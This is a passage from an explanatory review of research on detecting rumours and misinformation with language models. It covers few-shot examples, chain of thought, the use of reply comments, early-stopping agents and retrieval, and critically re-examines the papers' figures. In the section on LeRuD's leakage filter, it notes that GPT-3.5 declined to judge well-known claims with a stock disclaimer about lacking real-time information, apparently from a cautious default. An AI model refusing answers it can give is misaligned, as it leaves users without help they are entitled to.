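| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 64.5 | 64.0 |

For GPT-3.5, the hard examples again mainly restored lost accuracy. Its best score with them was 90.12%, or 310 of 344 articles, four more than with no examples. GLM-6B gained more, reaching 84.88% with three hard examples compared with 73.47% without any.

It's less clear that alternation caused the first remedy's gains. A prompt with one example has nothing to alternate, or at most a single pair to swap if "one" means one per label. Yet GLM-6B's accuracy with one example rose from 68.22% to 79.65%. The researchers may have used different examples, which could account for much of the gain. It's easier to see why hard examples would help, because they contradict a shortcut the model would otherwise take, as the excited post about the warehouse fire does in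 the worked prompt.

To see why examples lowered accuracy, Chen and colleagues asked the models to explain some of their wrong verdicts, and they describe three kinds of error. In some explanations, the analysis was sound but the verdict didn't follow from it. Others contained mistakes in the analysis, and still others discussed something unrelated to whether the article was true. The paper gives examples of each kind but no counts, so it's unclear which was most common.

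### Examples on the RumourEval tweets

Shehata, Cohen and Clarke (2024), in *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the veracity of rumours from RumourEval. They used three labelling schemes. The first offered "true" and "false", and the second added "unverified". In the third, the model first decided whether the rumour was verified and, if so, whether it was true or false. For the few-shot prompts, they tried two, four and six examples and reported the best result.

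| Model and labels | No examples | One example | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two labels | 0.679 | 0.607 | 0.538 |
| GPT-3.5, three labels | 0.643 | 0.679 | 0.571 |
| GPT-3.5, two steps | 0.429 | 0.464 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4, two labels | 0.714 | 0.643 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4, three labels | 0.393 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| GPT-4, two steps | 0.357 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

The few-shot score is below the zero-shot score in four of the six rows. But the test set has only 28 source tweets, so each one changes accuracy by about 0.036. GPT-4's fall from 0.714 to 0.607 is a difference of three tweets, and its zero-shot lead over the competition's baseline of 0.571 is four. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.8, so some of these differences could disappear in a second run. They call the effect of examples small and inconsistent.

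The choice of labels made a bigger difference. GPT-4's score fell from 0.714 to 0.393 when the prompt offered "unverified" as a third label, and adding examples never brought it back to the two-label score. In the two-step version, both models labelled most tweets "unverified", including rumours that had already proved false. The models in Ling and colleagues' tests also chose the cautious answer too readily.

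These results apply only to examples, because the prompts asked for the justification after the verdict.

### GPT-4 Turbo against human annotators

Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for chain of thought in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*. They tested four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 on posts from MuMiN, a collection of social media posts labelled using fact-checkers' verdicts. According to the abstract, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo with chain of thought, was right on 67.2% of the posts, compared with 70.1% for a panel of human annotators. The paper's comparison of prompts gives a higher figure for the same model and method.

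| GPT-4 Turbo prompt | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.6% | 76.0% |
| Examples | 68.9% | 79.1% |
| Chain of thought | 72.1% | 81.3% |

The paper does not explain the discrepancy between 67.2% and 72.1%. The discrepancy matters for the comparison with people, because the model is below the panel at 67.2% and above it at 72.1%.

The sample is very small. The models' accuracy, precision and recall all fit a test set of 61 posts, of which 44 were misinformation. The three accuracies in the table would then correspond to 40, 42 and 44 correct answers. A program that always answered "misinformation" would match chain of thought's accuracy of 72.1% and have a higher F1 of 83.8%. These counts are inferred, and they conflict with the paper's statement that 88% of the posts were misinformation. If that statement is right, the program's accuracy would be even higher, at 88%.

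Wojtczak and colleagues report that chain of thought was significantly better than the plain prompt in a McNemar test, which compares two methods on the items where they disagree. But with 61 posts and a net gain of four, the exact form of that test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even if every changed verdict was an improvement. The researchers may have used an approximation, or included the study's other questions about intent and emotion. The human panel's figure of 70.1% probably overstates how well an ordinary student would do, because the researchers chose its 18 members from a group of 25 students partly for how well their answers matched the dataset's labels.

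### Ten datasets and a comparison with fine-tuning

Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger benchmark in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, presented at the web and social media conference ICWSM. It covers ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian, and four tasks: detecting fake news, hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news, harmful tweets about COVID-19, and political leaning. The three prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 7B, are small open models from 2024.

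The researchers chose examples either at random or with a determinantal point process, which favours sets of examples that differ from one another. The process converts each text into a list of numbers, builds a table of how similar the texts are, and makes a set's chance of selection proportional to the determinant of its part of the table. For two texts with similarity *s*, on a scale where each text has similarity 1 to itself, the determinant is 1 − *s*². A pair with similarity 0.9 gets a weight of 0.19, and a pair with similarity 0.2 gets 0.96, so near-duplicates rarely appear together.

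Choosing diverse examples did not reliably help. In the ten-shot tests, diverse examples produced a higher F1 than random ones in only 8 of 24 comparisons. Using more examples did not always help either. With random examples, Llama's F1 on full hyperpartisan articles fell from 0.751 in the one-shot test to 0.587 in the ten-shot test, but on hyperpartisan headlines it rose from 0.758 to 0.798. Length might explain the difference, since ten full articles make a very long prompt, but the study did not test this.

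The same Llama model benefited more clearly from examples in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), a study of health misinformation in WhatsApp messages about vaccines. A few examples raised its macro-F1 substantially, and the gains levelled off at about eight.

Maggini and colleagues also compared chain of thought with codebooks, which are detailed instructions like those given to human annotators, with definitions, criteria and typical cases. They conclude that codebooks are generally the best way to prompt and that chain of thought is unreliable, but in their full results, each method had the higher F1 in 15 of the 30 comparisons across three models and ten datasets. Codebooks did better in all nine comparisons on harmful tweets, while chain of thought did better in all six on political leaning and five of the six on hyperpartisan news.

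Compared with the plain prompt, chain of thought raised F1 in 18 of the 30 cases, but some of the losses were severe. On English harmful tweets, Mistral Nemo's F1 fell from 0.720 to 0.252. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too little text in some of the languages, but that can't explain the drop in English. The prompt may have contributed, because it included instructions to "verify data" and detect "bot-like patterns", neither of which is possible from a single tweet. It also prints the label "neutral" once as "eutral". This may be a typesetting slip, but if the error was in the prompt the models received, it could have lowered scores, because the researchers counted irregular answers as wrong.

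Formatting could also have affected the fake news results. Half the articles in the Spanish test set are true and half are fake, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Mistral Nemo scored 14.5% with the plain prompt, and a lack of relevant facts alone should not put a model so far below chance. Qwen's F1 on the same articles fell from 0.659 in the nine-shot test to 0.236 in the ten-shot test, and one extra example per label is unlikely to explain the drop. Unreadable answers or confused labels seem more likely explanations, so the fake news scores are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

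By the researchers' count, language models fine-tuned on a dataset beat the same models with prompts in 28 of 33 comparisons. Smaller fine-tuned classifiers also did well. On hyperpartisan headlines, RoBERTa-large, with 354 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.850, compared with 0.811 for the best prompt. Formatting problems are less likely to have distorted that comparison than the one on fake news. But the fine-tuned models had the advantage of training on the same collections the test items came from, and Mu and colleagues' results on Twitter15 show how much of that advantage can disappear on newer posts.

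*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared nine models on 900 Reddit comments about three false claims. The models had to decide whether each comment spread the claim, challenged it or did neither. Small fine-tuned classifiers beat models prompted without examples, including newer commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompted models tended to miss comments that spread the claim. This task is closer to stance classification than to rumour detection, and the test did not show whether examples would have helped.

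### Models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer, even when the user doesn't ask for them. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt may therefore make little difference to these models, but examples could still show them what the labels mean.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, a 2026 benchmark of financial misinformation, found that examples helped some models. It tested them with zero, two and eight examples and no reference material to check the claims against. Versions that reason at length gained more from examples than versions that don't. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose the most, from 45.2% to 57.5% with eight examples. Larger models improved consistently, while smaller ones got worse as the number of examples rose. The highest accuracy was still only 58.4%, from GPT-4.1 with two examples. Examples can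 explain the task, but they don't supply the facts needed to check a claim, such as whether a company's reported profits are real.

In *MisSpans* (2026), where models had to find and classify the false passages in fake news, models built for reasoning tended to do worse than models of similar size that answer directly, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, sometimes gave too much weight to fine details. Giving it a single example improved its result by 5.3%, but one example seemed to help only the large models. On PolitiFact claims, reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones.

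These studies show that more reasoning does not necessarily improve a model's judgement of misinformation, and that a model's size affects whether it can use examples. None of them tests the latest models on rumour verdicts.

### Why the same prompt helps one model and hurts another

Researchers have tested few of the many explanations they have offered for these reversals. One of the best tested concerns examples that show only an answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks only for the answer. This makes it hard to measure what chain of thought adds, because the condition meant to exclude it already contains some.

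Researchers gave 29 open models a set of school maths problems, with and without five solved examples that showed only the final answers. Without the examples, 43.7% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and most of these long replies contained reasoning. With the examples, only 4.0% were that long, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The researchers then prevented reasoning in both conditions by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after 16 tokens. The same examples then raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so they were useful in themselves, but in the first test they had also led the models to stop reasoning.

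The example may also have suppressed GPT-3.5's reasoning in Chen and colleagues' test, where adding one example lowered accuracy by 20 points and asking for reasoning restored most of the loss. But suppressed reasoning can't explain all of the results. With no examples, asking for reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, and with one hard example it reached 85.47% without being asked to reason. GLM got worse when asked to reason after an example. If suppressed reasoning does cause part of the loss, examples with rationales should prevent that part, which supports the format of the worked prompt. No study here has tested this on rumours.

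Another explanation is that the content of the reasoning misleads the model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, though mainly with fine-tuned models. They trained Llama 2 7B on 18 datasets, once with answers alone and once with rationales that GPT-3.5 had written. Rationales greatly improved results in maths but lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, which included sentiment, topic and paraphrase tasks but no misinformation. The harm disappeared when they replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, so the extra length did not cause it.

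Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 questions that the model got wrong only after training with rationales. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it just repeated the question. In the other 2, the reasoning was sound but the answer contradicted it, which is the first kind of error in Chen and colleagues' list. The 11 losses are not evidence about few-shot prompts. The study's main evidence on prompting comes from a side experiment, in which GPT-3.5 answered the test questions with and without rationales. Again, rationales did not improve accuracy on every task. Harder tasks tended to gain more from rationales, but this link was weaker in prompting than in fine-tuning.

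A rationale can also direct a model's attention to a misleading cue. *RAAR* (2026), a study of misinformation detection across subjects, describes a PHEME tweet whose author had "heard it from a good source" that Vladimir Putin died after falling off a weasel that was riding a woodpecker. PHEME labels it a non-rumour, but a model classified it as a rumour, probably because it interpreted the phrase about the source literally. The worked prompt could encourage the same mistake, since two of its rationales give second-hand wording as a reason to answer "rumour". Adding an example of an obvious joke, with "none" in the claim field, would show that this rule doesn't apply to jokes.

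Written reasoning is most likely to help when the prompt contains something to work out, such as a conflict between "three people hurt" and "all four are in hospital". It can't supply a missing fact, whereas the searches in Zhang and Gao's method could. Examples are most useful when the prompt doesn't otherwise make clear what the labels mean or what form the answer should take. They can do harm when they are unrepresentative or give only answers to a question that needs reasoning. These studies give no basis for predicting which effect will be larger for a new model, so anyone setting up a prompt needs to test all four versions on the same labelled posts, using far more than 28 or 61.

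## Adding the replies and deciding when to judge

People who reply to a post sometimes supply facts that the prompt would otherwise lack. Suppose the bridge post draws these invented replies:

| Time after the post | Reply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | "Source?" | Doubt, but no information |
| 11 minutes | "Just drove over it, open both ways" | An eyewitness report against the claim |
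| 15 minutes | "Hope everyone's safe" | Nothing |
| 20 minutes | "My brother-in-law works for the council and says it's shut" | Second-hand support |
| 3 hours | "Council says it never closed" | News of an official denial |

These replies help in judging veracity, where the driver's reply is evidence and the council's denial nearly settles the question, but they don't change the label for detection under PHEME's definition. Adding replies also lengthens the prompt. Many have no bearing on whether the claim is true, and the most useful one here arrives three hours late.

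Replies can correct a misleading post quickly. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, studied 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts that had received a Community Note, a correction written and approved by X users. A trained classifier flagged 15% of the comments as corrections that gave reasons or evidence. The first such comment appeared a median of six minutes after the post, while the note took a median of 9.7 hours.

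The six-minute estimate may be too short. The classifier's scores on a test of 100 comments imply that about a third of its flags were wrong. The posts drew over 1,200 comments each on average, so the first comment flagged as a correction could easily be a false alarm. Among comments that linked to a fact-checking site, only about half came before the note. Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts at correction whether or not they were accurate.

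### LeRuD: style, conflicts and batches of comments

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?*, designed LeRuD, a method in which GPT-3.5 judges a post together with its comments. It uses no demonstrations and no training, and works as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model to estimate the post's credibility from its writing style and common sense. One post claimed that Samsung had paid Apple a billion-dollar fine in coins, using 30 trucks. With a plain request to verify the story, GPT-3.5 replied that it couldn't check specific news events. With the added instruction, it called the story implausible and answered "fake".
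2. The prompt also tells the model to look for rebuttals or conflicts in the comments. Without this, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "fake" whenever the comments contained no proof. It did so for a report of a 47-vehicle crash on a Chinese expressway, where people had merely expressed shock and asked why the road was open in fog. With the instruction, it noticed that nobody disputed the crash and answered "real".
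3. A program supplies the comments in batches of 100, in order of time, and repeats both instructions for each batch. The batches share one session, so the model can refer to its earlier answers. Its last answer is the verdict. Liu and colleagues chose 100 because accuracy fell sharply when the model received many more comments at once.

A false report that the actor Morgan Freeman had died shows how the verdict can change as comments arrive. The first comments mostly expressed sadness, and GPT-3.5 answered "real", partly because the post gave an exact time, place and cause of death. In the second batch, several people asked whether the story was a hoax, and the model switched to "fake". In the third, people wrote that others had already confirmed it was a rumour, so the model only had to repeat them.

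Liu and colleagues tested LeRuD on Weibo and on a combination of Twitter15 and Twitter16, from which they kept only the false rumours and non-rumours. Posts averaged 816 comments on Weibo and 232 on Twitter. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| LeRuD | 94.0 | 98.1 |
| Without the instruction on style and common sense | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Without the instruction on conflicts | 91.4 | 93.4 |
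| Without batches | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Best trained detector | 90.8 | 94.1 |
| Bi-GCN | 88.8 | 92.6 |

The instruction on conflicts mainly stopped the model from calling real posts fake. Without it, precision on Twitter fell from 91.6% to 85.3%, while recall rose slightly. Batches made a much bigger difference on Weibo, where posts had more comments.

Some of these differences involve few posts. The accuracies are consistent with test sets of 501 Twitter posts and 836 Weibo posts. If those sizes are right, LeRuD judged 16 more Twitter posts and 33 more Weibo posts correctly than the best trained detector, and using batches added only six correct verdicts on Twitter.

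### Why GPT-3.5 did so much worse in an earlier test

In 2023, Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the comments, and in some prompts the reply tree, but got far lower scores. They used all four labels of Twitter15 and the two labels of one PHEME event, the Sydney siege. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input | Twitter15, no examples | Twitter15, three examples | PHEME, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
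| Post only | 36.3 | 41.4 | 55.1 |
| Post and comments | 42.0 | 42.9 | 54.8 |
| Post, comments and reply tree | 34.5 | 42.6 | 53.1 |
| Bi-GCN, after training | 88.6 | – | 80.3 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | – | 50.0 |

Without examples, adding comments raised accuracy on Twitter15 by nearly six points, but also adding the reply tree lowered it to below where it started. Neither addition helped on PHEME, except that comments raised the larger GLM model's accuracy by four points, to only 61.7%.

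The experiments in *Moderation Matters* let us break down the gap between these results and LeRuD's. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) reran LeRuD with a later version of GPT-3.5, using all four Twitter labels and none of Liu and colleagues' data filters, and also tested a plain prompt.

| Test | Labels | Plain prompt with comments | LeRuD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Twitter15 | 4 | 42.0 | – |
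| Zeng and colleagues, Twitter15 and 16 | 4 | 63.3 | 78.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, Twitter15 and 16, filtered | 2 | – | 94.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Weibo | 2 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, Weibo, filtered | 2 | – | 98.1 |

On Twitter, the highest and lowest scores differ by 52 points. Restoring the other two labels and the unfiltered posts removes about 16 of those points, and replacing LeRuD with a plain prompt removes another 15. The remaining 21 separate two plain prompts tested on similar data, so neither the labels nor the filters explain them. The two prompts were worded differently and used different versions of GPT-3.5. The later version could read 16,000 tokens, probably more than the earlier one, so it may have seen more of the comments. This breakdown is approximate because each team used different test posts.

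Using two labels makes the task easier. A guess is more likely to be right, and the model no longer has to distinguish between true, false and unverified rumours, which often requires facts that neither the post nor the comments contain.

But the number of labels can't explain the drop on Weibo, where both teams used two. Liu and colleagues' filters probably contributed. They removed duplicates, posts on sensitive subjects such as violence, and posts that mainly expressed opinions. If 836 posts remained, the filters had removed about four-fifths of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a Weibo post, labelled "non-rumour", that is a motivational message about changing one's outlook on life. A filter for opinions would rightly remove it, because it makes no sense to ask whether such a post is fake or real.

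On PHEME, the wording of the question may have been a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues asked the models whether a post was fake or true, which is not what PHEME's rumour label records. Bi-GCN avoids this problem because it learns from the training posts how the dataset uses its labels.

### What LeRuD's leakage filter can show

Liu and colleagues filtered the posts for leakage, since GPT-3.5 might reproduce a verdict from its training data instead of judging the post. They first asked the model to verify each post with a plain prompt. They dropped the post if the output described the facts and gave a verdict, and kept it if the output stated that the model couldn't judge. This removed 18.8% of the Twitter posts and 4.3% of the Weibo posts.

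A refusal is weak evidence that the model had never seen the claim. GPT-3.5 gave January 2022 as the end of its training data, years after these posts appeared. It confirmed that Kenny Baker, who played R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, had died in 2016, so the filter removed that post. But it declined to judge a post from the same month about a North Korean diplomat's defection from the London embassy, which news outlets worldwide had reported. It also declined to judge the Morgan Freeman hoax, and a post about the Paris attacks passed the filter too. The refusals that Liu and colleagues print repeat the same stock reply about lacking real-time information, which may reflect a cautious default more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

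Refusals also depend on the prompt, as the Samsung example shows. Knowledge that doesn't show up under one wording could still influence the answer under another. The filter removes the most obvious cases of leakage, but posts written after the model's training ended would be a firmer test.

Liu and colleagues also note that the rationales for the surviving posts cite writing style, detail, plausibility and commenters' attitudes instead of remembered facts. A rationale can leave out something that affected the verdict, so this doesn't rule out leakage either. If the rationales are accurate, the reliance on style is another concern, because Singh and colleagues found that rewriting an article in a different style could badly mislead a model. GPT-3.5 judged a report of a knife attack on a Swiss train to be true partly because it was specific and read like ordinary news. The same reasoning led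 to its first, wrong verdict on Morgan Freeman.

### Condensing the replies before the model reads them

Batches let a model process every comment, but most of the text may still be irrelevant. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 discard replies that had nothing to do with whether the post was true. The shortened reply trees improved the accuracy of all four models on PHEME. Describing the tree formally, as a list of nodes and the links between them, also helped GPT-3.5.

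Zeng and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, SePro, after finding that GPT-3.5 did best with a moderate number of comments. SePro represents each thread as two graphs. One links each comment to the comment or post it answers, and the other links comments with similar wording. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each comment, then picks the thread's 50 most important comments. If it drops a comment but keeps a reply to it, the reply moves up one level in the reply tree.

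SePro selects up to 50 more comments from the direct replies. It discards very short ones and ranks the rest by entropy:

H(c) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word in comment c. A comment with many different words scores higher than a short or repetitive one. The score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a long joke could outrank "Just drove over it, open both ways".

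The prompt then asks GPT-3.5 to consider several clues in turn: the post's style and consistency, both sets of comments, how the post spread, and the trained network's prediction. A second version, SePro-U, needs no labelled posts. It combines the two networks, divides the comments into about 50 clusters and keeps the best-connected comments from each. Its prompt contains no prediction from a trained network.

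Zeng and colleagues trained on the oldest 80% of the posts and tested on the newest 10%, with the rest held back for tuning. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Twitter, four labels | Weibo, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 63.3 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 65.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5, ReAct | 76.5 | 86.6 |
| LeRuD | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| SePro-U | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| SePro | 91.6 | 95.1 |
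| SBAG, the best trained detector | 94.2 | 95.7 |

SePro-U beat the best other prompting method by 2.3 points on Twitter and 2.8 on Weibo. SePro's lead was much larger, probably in large part because its prompt includes the trained network's prediction. A graph attention network with no language model scored 88.0% on Twitter and 92.4% on Weibo.

The comparison with trained detectors is less reliable. The Weibo results for four of them, including Bi-GCN, match Liu and colleagues' published figures to four decimal places. Liu and colleagues used the filtered posts and split the data differently into training and test sets, so Zeng and colleagues probably copied the figures. That could make the trained detectors look better than they would on the newest posts, where Mu and colleagues saw Bi-GCN's accuracy fall sharply.

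SePro reached 96.7% on Weibo with GPT-4o in place of GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that leakage may have affected their results, since the datasets are old enough to have been in the models' training data. Their best setting of 50 comments may not suit newer models, which can process much longer inputs.

A newer model could instead select replies by their content. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude 4.5 judged whether each of 500 comments was a reasoned correction and, without being given examples, agreed with human annotators on 93% of them. Corrections are rare, so always answering "no" would probably score about 85%, which makes the result less impressive. Still, this approach selects replies for relevance, unlike selecting by entropy.

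### Deciding when enough replies have arrived

Waiting for replies gives a model more evidence but also gives the rumour more time to spread. In tests for *RumorGuard* (2026), all the trained detectors had relatively low accuracy with the post alone and improved substantially as comments arrived. On Twitter16, however, several became slightly less accurate after 12 hours, which the researchers attribute to noise in the later comments.

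Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, tried to avoid the wait for replies by having a tuned language model write extra comments. They had found that detectors work best with many comments in both training and testing, which puts them at a disadvantage on new posts with few replies. The artificial comments improved existing detectors on four datasets, but they can't add new information about the event. A generated comment about cracked pillars might be plausible, but it wouldn't come from someone who had driven over the bridge.

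Another option is to train a small neural network to decide when to stop waiting for replies. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, this network, the agent, decides after each post about a claim whether to continue or stop. The language model reads the posts and gives a verdict only after the agent stops. This saves a lot of computation, because asking the model again after every reply in a thread of 232 comments would make it read about 27,000 posts in total, counting repeats.

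To train the agent, the researchers took 50 labelled claims and recorded the language model's verdict after each post. They used these verdicts to build three examples of stopping behaviour, which they call experts. Suppose a claim is a rumour and the model's verdicts are "non-rumour", "rumour", "non-rumour", "rumour", "rumour" and "rumour". The early-action expert stops at the second post, the first time the verdict is right. The conservative expert stops at the fourth, from which point the verdict stays right. The misleading expert covers claims that the model still gets wrong after reading every post, and it stops at the post from which the verdict stays wrong.

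The agent learns to imitate the first two experts and to avoid behaving like the misleading one. In simplified form, training minimises

0.7 D(agent, conservative) + 0.15 D(agent, early-action) − 0.15 D(agent, misleading) − 0.01 H(agent)

where D measures how much two patterns of behaviour differ, and H measures the randomness of the agent's choices. The last term encourages the agent to try different stopping points during training.

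The next table shows the results with GPT-4o mini. HEARD is an earlier method that trains its own detector and delays its verdict until it predicts that the verdict will stop changing. It normally learns from far more labelled data, but here it had only the same small sample. Where a cell has two figures, the first is macro-F1 and the second is the average share of posts read.

| Dataset | First post only | With the agent | HEARD |
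|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 0.604 | 0.646, 21% | 0.501, 27% |
| Twitter | 0.535 | 0.702, 53% | 0.627, 65% |
| BEARD, built for early detection | 0.445 | 0.546, 55% | 0.553, 34% |
| COVID-19 tweets | 0.578 | 0.586, 37% | 0.530, 18% |

The agent did better than judging from the first post alone on all four datasets, though barely on the COVID-19 tweets. It beat HEARD on both measures for PHEME and Twitter. On BEARD, HEARD had a slightly higher F1 and read fewer posts.

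The agent's stopping point also varied widely between runs. On Twitter, the share of posts it read had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over five runs. This share doesn't measure delay directly, because a fifth of a thread might arrive in ten minutes or in two days. It also can't be calculated while a thread is still growing, because the final length is unknown.

The weights in the formula control the balance between judging early and judging accurately. When the researchers gave the conservative expert less weight, the agent generally stopped sooner, but F1 fell. Their default of 0.7 produced the highest average F1 of the settings they tried. A newsroom only deciding which posts to check first might accept more errors for an earlier verdict, while a platform that removes posts might prefer to wait.

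An agent trained on old events may not stop at the right time for a new one. When the researchers trained the agent on PHEME and tested it on the COVID-19 tweets, it read only 2% of the posts, and GPT-4o mini's F1 was 0.521. Training the agent on the Twitter dataset instead raised the F1 to 0.546, still below the 0.578 that the model achieved from the first post alone. The weaker Llama 3 8B improved from 0.378 to 0.442 with the agent trained on PHEME and to 0.461 with the one trained on the Twitter dataset. The researchers suggest training the agent on a few labelled claims from the new event, but an editor may not have any when the story breaks.

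## Adding outside evidence and web search

Suppose that an hour after the earthquake, before any useful replies have arrived, an editor asks a model whether the Northgate bridge is closed. The model has only the post and its training, which ended months earlier. It may have learned that the bridge exists, or that small earthquakes rarely damage concrete pillars. Those facts affect how plausible the closure sounds, but the model needs information from after the earthquake to find out whether the bridge is shut.

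A new post can make a claim that rests on old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) had six models write fact-checks of claims that professional fact-checkers had covered only after the models' training data ended. For some claims, the models' fact-checks closely resembled the published articles. Some of these claims concerned historical events or established policies, while others were newly worded but a model could judge them by combining older facts. For example, if a new post wrongly stated that Northgate is the oldest bridge in the county, a model could spot the error from memory. Researchers who test only on recent claims to avoid leakage therefore also need to check that judging those claims requires recent facts.

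### From the post to the evidence

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt. For the bridge post, it might work like this:

1. Form a query. A search for "Northgate bridge shut cracks" will mostly find pages that repeat the rumour. A second search, for "Northgate bridge council traffic", is more likely to find a page that could contradict it.
2. Fetch documents. A web search covers today's news but can return anything that anyone has published. A fixed database gives its owner control over quality but contains only what somebody has added.
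3. Select the useful ones. A notice about last spring's closure for painting matches the query well and has no bearing on the claim. Five websites that quote the same post amount to one source.
4. Place them in the prompt, each with its publisher, date and time.
5. Judge the claim against them.

Databases often select documents by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

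cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The measure mainly reflects subject matter, so "the bridge is shut" and "the bridge is not shut" can score almost as high as two identical sentences. A high score shows that a document is worth reading, but not whether it supports the claim.

The worked prompt also needs a new rule, because it tells the model to use only the post. The rule could allow "the post and the evidence below", followed by the documents:

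```
EVIDENCE
Document 1. Valley News, today, 15:10: Residents say the Northgate
bridge is closed. The council has not commented.
Document 2. Council traffic page, today, 15:40: All bridges are open.
Inspections continue.
```

The residents in the news story may have read the same post, so the story may not be independent confirmation. The council page contradicts the closure but doesn't settle whether the pillar is cracked. For veracity, the closure claim is now probably false. For detection under PHEME's definition, the page doesn't change the answer, just as a late reply wouldn't.

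*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could settle many claims from memory, but that their accuracy with evidence depended on the length of the prompt and the position of the relevant passage. Retrieving more documents raises the chance of including the right one, but also gives the model more text to search.

*HRDE* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind for Chinese health rumours. It collected documents from 19 trusted websites, updated the collection daily, and searched it by both keyword and embedding. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an imaginary reference document about the user's text, and the system kept the retrieved passages that best matched it. A larger fine-tuned Qwen model then gave a verdict and an explanation. HRDE's average accuracy was 91.0%, higher than that of a GPT-4 model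 from late 2023. But GPT-3.5 had written the rumours in the dataset from questions people had asked on health websites. HRDE's models were trained on material from the same dataset, so part of the score may come from recognising how GPT-3.5 writes.

### Fact-check summaries against web search

The largest comparison of memory, web search and a chosen database is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which DeVerna, Yang and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, released in 2024 and early 2025. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on 6,137 claims. For each claim, they could choose one of six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that they had too little information.

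In the first condition, each model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, though models with web search could look for more. In the second, a program also searched a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and added the three, six or nine closest matches to the claim. The researchers call this curated context. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models.

| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
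|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Answering from memory, the best model, o1, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.38. PolitiFact had labelled 1,931 of the claims "false", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 31% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. However, the program's macro-F1 would be only 0.08. The task is hard partly because the scale is so fine that "mostly false" counts as completely wrong if PolitiFact chose "false". The paper cites an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it had only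 two labels to choose from.

Models that reason at length gained little over standard ones. Three of the four beat their standard counterparts, by about 0.06 on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse. The summaries helped far more, raising macro-F1 by 233% on average according to the paper. That figure is the mean of 35 relative gains, and low starting scores inflate it. A Llama model that rose from 0.15 to 0.66 contributes 351%, while GPT-4o with web search, which rose from 0.76 to 0.92, contributes 21%. If each model counts once, except the two Gemini models tested both with and without search, which count twice, the average score still rises by about 175%, from 0.30 to 0.83, with six summaries.

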